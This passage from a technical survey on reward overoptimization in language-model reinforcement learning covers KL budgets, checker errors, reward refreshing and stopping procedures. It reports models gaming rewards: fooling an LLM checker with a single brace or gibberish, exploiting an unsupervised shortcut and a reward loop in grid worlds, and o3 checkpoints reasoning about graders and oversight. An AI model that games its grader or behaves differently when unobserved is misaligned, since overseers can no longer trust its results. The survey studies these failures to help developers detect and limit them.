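The same company, using the same algorithm, thus ran 10,400 steps on checkable rewards but only 400 on preference rewards. This 26-fold difference fits the idea that a more robust reward permits more optimization, but it isn't a ratio of two measured peaks in quality. The tasks and starting policies were different, and *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't report how quality would have changed with 200 or 800 steps of preference rewards. The falling curve is for Codeforces, which measures programming, so it shows a loss of programming skill but doesn't show whether the answers became less helpful.

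### When the checked skill improves and others decline

An accurate checker can still permit too much optimization if it measures only part of what the developers want. *Tulu 3* trained models on mathematics and on instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required format. Its GSM8K experiments went through the training problems about 13 times. Weaker penalties let the policy move further from its starting point. Test accuracy on the targeted skill improved, but the average over all benchmarks usually fell as KL grew, although in one comparison the run with the most KL had the highest average.

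The paper calls this overoptimization, although the policy didn't need to fool the answer checker. The policy lost skills that earned no reward. The final 8-billion-parameter model's results show this on a small scale.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics, trained) | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH (mathematics, trained) | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval (instructions, trained) | 81.1 | 82.4 |
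| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 64.4 | 64.8 |

Some runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, but these models tended to do worse on other benchmarks. When performance peaks therefore depends on what counts as the true reward. With the same checker and policy, a team that wants only a math solver can train longer than a team that wants a general assistant. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* bases its argument for dropping the KL penalty only on whether the reward stays accurate, but a penalty can also preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

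### Wrong answers that pass

Some checkers are language models, which accept correct answers that a strict rule would reject for their wording. These checkers have the same weaknesses as reward models. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a policy trained against a 1.5-billion-parameter checker learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long meaningless text. The checker accepted these answers, accuracy on the evaluation fell, and training eventually collapsed.

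Rule-based checkers also make errors, and developers have to choose which kind to reduce. The DAPO team rewrote its math problems so that every answer is an integer, which makes answers easier to compare. The NVIDIA team accepted an answer if either of two checking programs did. If each program wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 1% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent, this rule cuts wrong rejections to 0.25% but raises wrong acceptances to about 2%. The trade becomes less attractive as optimization increases, because wrong rejections mostly waste good responses, while wrong acceptances can be exploited by the optimizer.

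For code, the NVIDIA team's reward was the fraction of tests that a program passed. This rewards partial progress, but it also gives 0.9 to a wrong program that passes nine tests in ten. Even a program that passes every test may be wrong. Repeated sampling returns such a program once, while training on it also makes similar programs more likely.

A small KL penalty gives almost no protection against this. In the earlier example of sampling until a test passes, 10% of attempts were correct and another 4.5% were wrong but passed. The smallest change that makes the policy always pass keeps that ratio and has a KL divergence of 1.93 nats from the original policy. For a policy that produces only the wrong responses that pass, the divergence is 3.10 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalties for the two policies differ by about 0.001 points of reward, which is far too little to steer training toward the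 correct responses.

Patching a reward can also create a new exploit. In the visual-spatial experiments, the model sometimes passed the format check by leaving its reasoning section empty and giving only an answer. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses just repeated the empty markers. In the third stage of NVIDIA's long run, responses suddenly grew longer because the model kept repeating its answer without stopping, so the team added a penalty for responses that don't end properly.

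### Observed and hidden rewards

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) measures what a checker misses by using small grid worlds in which a program computes two rewards. The agent trains on the observed reward, while the hidden reward also counts what the designers want. In the Absent Supervisor world, the agent can take a shortcut across a tile that is punished only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward counts the violation either way. In the Boat Race world, the agent should complete laps, but it can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

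Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.01. Before training, all four scored near the minimum and showed no comparable gap between the two rewards. The table gives approximate scores for the larger models after training.

| Task | Model size | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
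| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race | 7 and 14 billion | 22 | 0 |

In Absent Supervisor, the two smaller models had a hidden reward near zero. The paper describes the gap as narrower at 14 billion parameters, but by these figures it is 15 points for both larger models. In those models, the hidden reward still rose well above its starting level, so training was useful but left part of the goal unmet. The 14-billion-parameter runs on these two tasks stopped before they fully converged.

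In Boat Race, by contrast, the observed reward already favors the intended behavior. A policy that completed laps would earn about 50 points, more than twice what the back-and-forth exploit earns, but the policy settled on the exploit before it had tried a full lap. A more robust reward wouldn't necessarily help, because the algorithm failed to find the best policy even for the reward it had.

Several changes to training failed to prevent these outcomes: crediting individual steps instead of whole episodes, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves, and an entropy bonus. Increasing the entropy bonus tenfold made the model's output incoherent.

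The agents' prompts gave only the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves, so the models may have had no way to know what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao tested this with an untrained 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on Boat Race. Telling it to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22, while a reasoning version reached 48 without being told. Part of the failure was therefore due to a missing instruction. Developers can give that instruction in a toy world, but they can't list everything they want from a coding agent.

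### Policies that look for the reward

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason about what the grader will reward without special prompting. In one example, a late checkpoint received a prompt for a random odd number, along with an apparently stray block of metadata showing that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

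A policy can exploit a reward by habit, without any notion of being graded. It can also reason about what the grader wants and act on that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues devised a way to measure it:

1. Write synthetic documents stating that graders reward one coding style, such as list comprehensions, while the user or the developer prefers the alternative, for-loops.
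2. Write a second set with the preferences reversed.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Measure how often each copy uses list comprehensions, and subtract the second rate from the first.

If the rates are 80% and 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 points. If a model's preference for list comprehensions came only from the documents mentioning them, it would appear in both copies, and the gap would be near zero.

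The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between other authorities stayed comparatively flat and near zero. In tests where completing a task required breaking a promise or falsifying a log, the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on which behavior it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, they measured a 120-billion-parameter open model before and after training it to exploit rewards, and the gap rose from 33 to 86 points.

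The o3 result comes from one training run, with no comparison between weak and strong graders, so it can't show whether better checkers would have slowed the trend. Højmark and colleagues argue that even a perfect grader might not be enough, since a reward-seeking policy and a well-intentioned one can behave identically when a grader is present and differently when it is absent. A robust reward makes more optimization safe on graded tasks, but it may not do so on ungraded ones.

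Training can favor reward-seeking because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever patterns of reasoning lead to reward, starting from how common each pattern was beforehand. A narrow trick, such as skipping a difficult test, earns reward in a few environments. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all of them, so it can become dominant even if it starts out rare. *Physics of RL* shows in a mathematical toy model that when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, more varied training can still make it dominant. The boundary is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so making the trait ten times rarer raises the required variety by a roughly constant factor. This conflicts with the advice in *Scaling Up RL* to train on varied tasks so that the policy doesn't learn narrow patterns. Variety may discourage narrow exploits while favoring a general tendency to look for exploits,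 but the evidence for the second effect so far is a toy model.

### A reward is robust only against particular policies

A flaw in a checker doesn't affect training if the policy never finds it. R1-Zero's run produced about 5.3 million responses, at 512 per step. Suppose that in a run of this size, 1% of the responses are attempts at tasks that the policy can pass only by exploiting a flaw. If the policy finds the flaw once in 100,000 of these attempts, the expected number of successes is about 0.5, and the reward looks sound. If a stronger policy finds it once in 1,000 attempts, the expected number is 53, without counting the additional successes as training makes the exploit more likely. The same checker and number of steps could therefore be safe for the weaker policy but unsafe for the stronger one.

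Reward-seeking could raise the rate further, because a policy that reasons about its grader can look for flaws instead of finding them by chance. By the end of capabilities training, OpenAI observed elaborate reasoning about grading and oversight in some scenarios, which made it hard to tell whether the model believed it was in training or in an evaluation.

More capable policies also have less need to cheat. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model earned more hidden reward than the 7-billion one. The false passes in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments were accidents, which become rarer as skill grows, but an exploit such as rewriting the tests takes skill. The danger is therefore greatest when a policy can't solve a task but can defeat its checker. Developers give policies harder tasks as they improve, so a checker's record on last year's tasks and policies is weak evidence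 that it will withstand the same amount of optimization now.

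## How should a team match optimization to the reward it has?

Before a long run, a team needs to know how far it can optimize the policy against its reward before quality drops. It can check the reward's accuracy on a benchmark, search for bad outputs that score highly, or track quality with an independent judge during training.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Accuracy is a good guide for choosing a reward model when optimization is light. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which test whether a reward model can pick the one good response out of four. They then used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. But best-of-16 uses at most 1.84 nats of KL divergence, so this result doesn't show which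 reward models would still choose good responses from 1,000 samples.

The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models. The worst ones led to worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to policies of similar quality. For each reward model, the researchers reported the best checkpoint across several settings, so a reward model whose policy collapsed soon after its peak would look as good as one whose policy reached the same peak and never declined.

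Some reward models with high scores did badly in PPO because they came from a different version of the language model than the policy did. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) show a collapse that accuracy did not predict. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two judges that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The table gives results on three preference benchmarks.

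| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.1%, 87.9%, 65.2% | 74.7%, 88.5%, 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons | 40.0%, 20.1%, 36.9% | 59.0%, 36.7%, 62.4% |
| Quality of the trained policy | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both runs. Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to verdicts that were right for the wrong reasons. In their example, someone's presentation went badly, and a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained with that judge can earn reward by adding bullet points to any reply.

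Across all the judges used to train policies, the quality of the final policy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the judge's accuracy, but 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of its verdicts that had both the right answer and sound reasons. Much of this contrast comes from the one collapsed run. Among the six other judges, the published scores imply correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide among the judges that worked, but it did not identify the one that failed. The stricter measure needs a strong language model to write reference reasons and compare them with the judge's, and it can't assess a reward model that outputs only a number.

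*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models match the preferences of individual users, reports rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.37 between scores on three benchmarks and results after PPO. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, and with so few, even 0.37 could easily be chance.

### Attacks and independent judges

A successful attack on a reward proves that the reward has a flaw, but a failed attack doesn't rule flaws out, because it may have searched in the wrong place. No study appears to have compared attack success rates across many reward models with the results of training on them. The hardening experiments described earlier suggest at most a loose connection. Adv-RM stopped its own attack and allowed longer training, but Tamber and colleagues' hardened reward model produced slightly better policies even though word substitutions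 still almost always fooled it. A team can use attacks to learn which exploits to look for during a run, but not to determine how many steps the run can have.

A team can measure the peak directly with an independent judge. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, regular tests on other benchmarks revealed the collapse while the reward was still rising. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends evaluating the final system with human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

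The judge has to compare enough responses to detect small differences between checkpoints. With n comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is at most 0.5/√n, so 100 comparisons leave a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. If a judge truly prefers one checkpoint to another 55% of the time, a team needs about 780 comparisons to detect the preference four times out of five. A team that makes only 100 comparisons could train well past the peak before noticing.

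### Why a flat reward slows training

Hardening a reward can make it less effective for training a policy, even if its accuracy stays the same. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* explains this through reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores vary across the current policy's responses to a prompt. This variance depends on the distances between scores, which can change without affecting accuracy because accuracy depends only on the scores' order.

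Suppose a policy has two equally likely responses to a prompt. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the responses correctly, but the variance of the scores is 0.16 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. In basic policy gradient training, the push toward a response is its probability times the difference between its score and the average. For the better response, that is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 with the first reward model and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 with the second. With small updates and no KL penalty, training with the second reward model takes 40 times as long to reach the same policy quality.

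The paper proves a general version of this result. The time that any reward, including the true one, needs to rise by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is an average over the training prompts under the starting policy. In the example, this minimum is about 12 times as long for the second reward model. A small gradient at the start wouldn't prove much by itself, since the gradient might grow quickly. The proof rules this out by showing that low variance also makes the higher derivatives of the objective small.

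The paper also proves that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slower than one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. The inaccurate model might, for example, score one excellent response far above all the others and rank every remaining pair wrongly. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy with higher variance sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward.

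Multiplying every score by the same number changes the variance but not what the policy can learn from the reward, and GRPO undoes the change when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Flattening is harmful when it is uneven. For example, a hardened reward model might still separate good responses from gibberish but give nearly equal scores to all the sensible responses that the policy produces. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation then mostly magnifies noise. Methods that penalize extreme scores could have this effect. A team can check for it before training by scoring a few hundred groups of responses with the old and new reward models on a common scale.

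The same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues got poor results when the reward model and the policy came from different versions of a model.

### What refreshing the reward should gain

A team that knows where quality peaks can stop optimizing there. To go further, it can make the reward more robust once before training, or update it during training with comparisons of the policy's latest responses.

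Gao and colleagues derive the gain from refreshing from their curve for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose a team splits the distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. Each round covers a distance of d/k and gains

(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)).

Adding up k such rounds gives

d(α − β log d + β log k),

which exceeds the gain from a single round by **βd log k**.

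Suppose α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and d = 5. A single round gains 0.89 standard deviations of gold reward and ends slightly past the peak in gold reward. Four rounds, each with a distance of 1.25, gain 0.57 each, or 2.28 in total. The difference is 0.2 × 5 × log 4, or about 1.4.

The formula also implies that both the distance at the peak and the gain there grow in proportion to k. In the example, four rounds would move the peak from 20 nats to 321 and raise it from 0.90 to 3.59. No experiment has confirmed increases of this size, and they depend on strong assumptions:

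- α and β stay the same, so each new reward model is as reliable near the latest policy as the first one was near the starting policy.
- Distances add up from round to round.
- No round is very short. The curve is infinitely steep at zero, so with enough rounds the formula would promise an unlimited gain.

Gao and colleagues point out that refreshing doesn't reduce the losses captured by α, such as those from random noise in the scores. It also can't correct a bias that the annotators bring to every round.

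### Four rounds in practice

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

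Refreshing moved the decline to much higher KL and improved quality. In the first round, the gold score became negative beyond about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive there. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from its original version every round. Reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons did somewhat worse but still clearly better than in the first round. They had no more data than the first reward model, so fresher comparisons must have helped. Averaging the reward models from different rounds, or their scores, was little better than using the latest one, although combining scores worked better with 160-million-parameter reward models.

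When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, it never recovered from early overoptimization, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. When they started from a mixture of the old policy's initial and final parameters, results improved steadily, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

These results support refreshing the reward model, but they don't confirm the log k formula. The formula assumes that each round starts where the last one ended, and that approach failed. In the best recipe, every round restarted from the same point with a better reward model, so the distances didn't add up. But the formula also assumes short rounds, and these ran long enough to overoptimize, so a round that continued from the last one started with an already overoptimized policy. A fairer test would divide the same total number of steps into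 one, two, four and eight rounds.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest scores. The distributions diverged again at high KL in every round. This comparison ignores which response received which score, so a proxy that gave the right set of scores to the wrong responses would still match the gold distribution.

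### Updating the reward at every step

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model after every policy update without collecting new labels. R2M gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal vectors that the policy computes for each token. A small added module combines these with the reward model's own representation of the response. For each reward model update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treats the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trains only the small module and the final scoring layer.

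R2M raised the length-corrected win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on AlpacaEval 2.0 to 34.5%, from 28.4% with RLOO on a fixed reward model. On summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy went from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. Feeding in the hidden states without training the module made the policy worse than ordinary RLOO.

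The policies also reached higher KL with R2M, which Huang, Xia and colleagues take as a sign that the reward resists exploitation. But the higher KL could also come from the part of R2M's loss that pushes scores within a group further apart, which raises reward variance and should make the policy learn faster. Without that part, the win rate was 32.3%. The paper compares policies after a fixed amount of training and doesn't track independent quality as KL grows, so it shows that quality was higher at that point but not whether the KL at which quality peaks changed. It also doesn't test the log k formula.

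The labels are another weakness. If the highest-scoring response is an exploit, R2M trains the reward model to prefer it. The hidden states may offset this, since they differed clearly between exploiting and normal responses in the researchers' tests. But without checks by a person or an independent judge, there is no sure way to discover such a mistake. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also improves the reward model on the policy's own responses during training, and argues that a fixed reward model makes exploitation worse.

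### What the options cost

| Option | Extra labels | Reported computation |
|---|---|---|
| Stop earlier | Only for evaluation | Less than a full run |
| Harden once with Adv-RM | No human labels | 672 A100-hours instead of 224 |
| Refresh in four rounds | 1,000 comparisons per round | About 35 A100-hours per seed, plus 18 hours of scoring |
| Update at every step with R2M | None | A negligible increase, according to its developers |

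The hours are not comparable between rows because Adv-RM trained an 8-billion-parameter policy and Wolf and colleagues trained one about a twentieth of that size, so the ratios are more useful. Two rounds of Adv-RM tripled the hours for a run, and four rounds of refreshing took roughly four times as many hours as one, since each round repeats the whole training. Scoring the results took a third of the time in the refreshing experiment, so a team should also plan time for evaluation.

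With human annotators, labels may cost more than computation. If the KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues propose, each additional nat requires 2.7 times as many labels. Likewise, in the log k formula, each doubling of the number of rounds doubles the labels but adds the same gain, 0.69 standard deviations in the example above.

For a single run, stopping at the peak is probably the best choice. Hardening the reward is easier to justify when many runs will share it, and refreshing it is easier to justify when the policy has to move far from its starting point. These recommendations are judgments, because no study has compared all three approaches on the same task with the same budget.

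### An example of a stopping procedure

Suppose a team plans several GRPO runs with the same policy and reward model. It could proceed as follows:

1. Sample groups of responses from the policy and check that the reward model's scores separate them.
2. Run three small pilots with different random seeds, the planned learning rate and fewer prompts per step. Save a checkpoint every 50 steps, and continue until quality has clearly fallen.
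3. Have an independent judge compare each checkpoint with the starting policy on about 800 held-out prompts. Ask people to recheck 200 of the comparisons, mostly from late checkpoints.
4. Stop the full runs at the earliest of the three peaks.
5. Repeat the measurement after any change of reward model, policy or optimizer.

The first step rests on the theory of reward variance and the experiments that support it. The evidence is strong for running past the peak and for using a judge other than the reward model, because the proxy reward kept rising while quality declined in many of the experiments described so far. The human check matters because language model judges missed many of the exploits that people recognized. The numbers of seeds, checkpoints and human comparisons are judgment calls, as is the use of small pilots. A small pilot uses fewer prompts per step, which makes the updates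 noisier and adds KL without progress, so it will probably peak too early and give a cautious estimate.

The curve from Gao and colleagues shows why it is reasonable to stop at the earliest peak. If a run stops at a fraction x of the distance to its peak, it keeps a share of the peak gain equal to

x(1 − log x),

whatever the values of α and β. Without a KL penalty, distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the pilots peaked at steps 400, 500 and 620, stopping at 400 would keep 100%, 98% and 93% of their gains. Stopping at half the distance keeps 85%, while going twice as far as the peak leaves only 61%. The size of the safety margin is still a judgment, because this curve comes from PPO and may not fit the team's own runs.

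The last step has good support. A new reward model can move the peak, a new policy can change the reward variance, and the two optimizers that Gao and colleagues compared peaked at very different KL divergences. The evidence on policy size is conflicting, so substituting a pilot with a smaller policy is risky.

Best-of-n needs no pilot training. A team can draw N responses per prompt once, have the judge rate them, and calculate the average quality for every smaller n, as Gao and colleagues did. If i − 1 of the N responses have a lower proxy score than a given response, the chance that best-of-n would select that response from a random subset of n is

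C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

A team that will train only once can skip the pilots, save checkpoints during the real run and keep the best one. The highest of many noisy scores overstates that checkpoint's quality, so the team should measure it again on new prompts. Even after a pilot, the team should keep checking the full run with the judge, because more prompts per step give the policy more chances to find a rare exploit.
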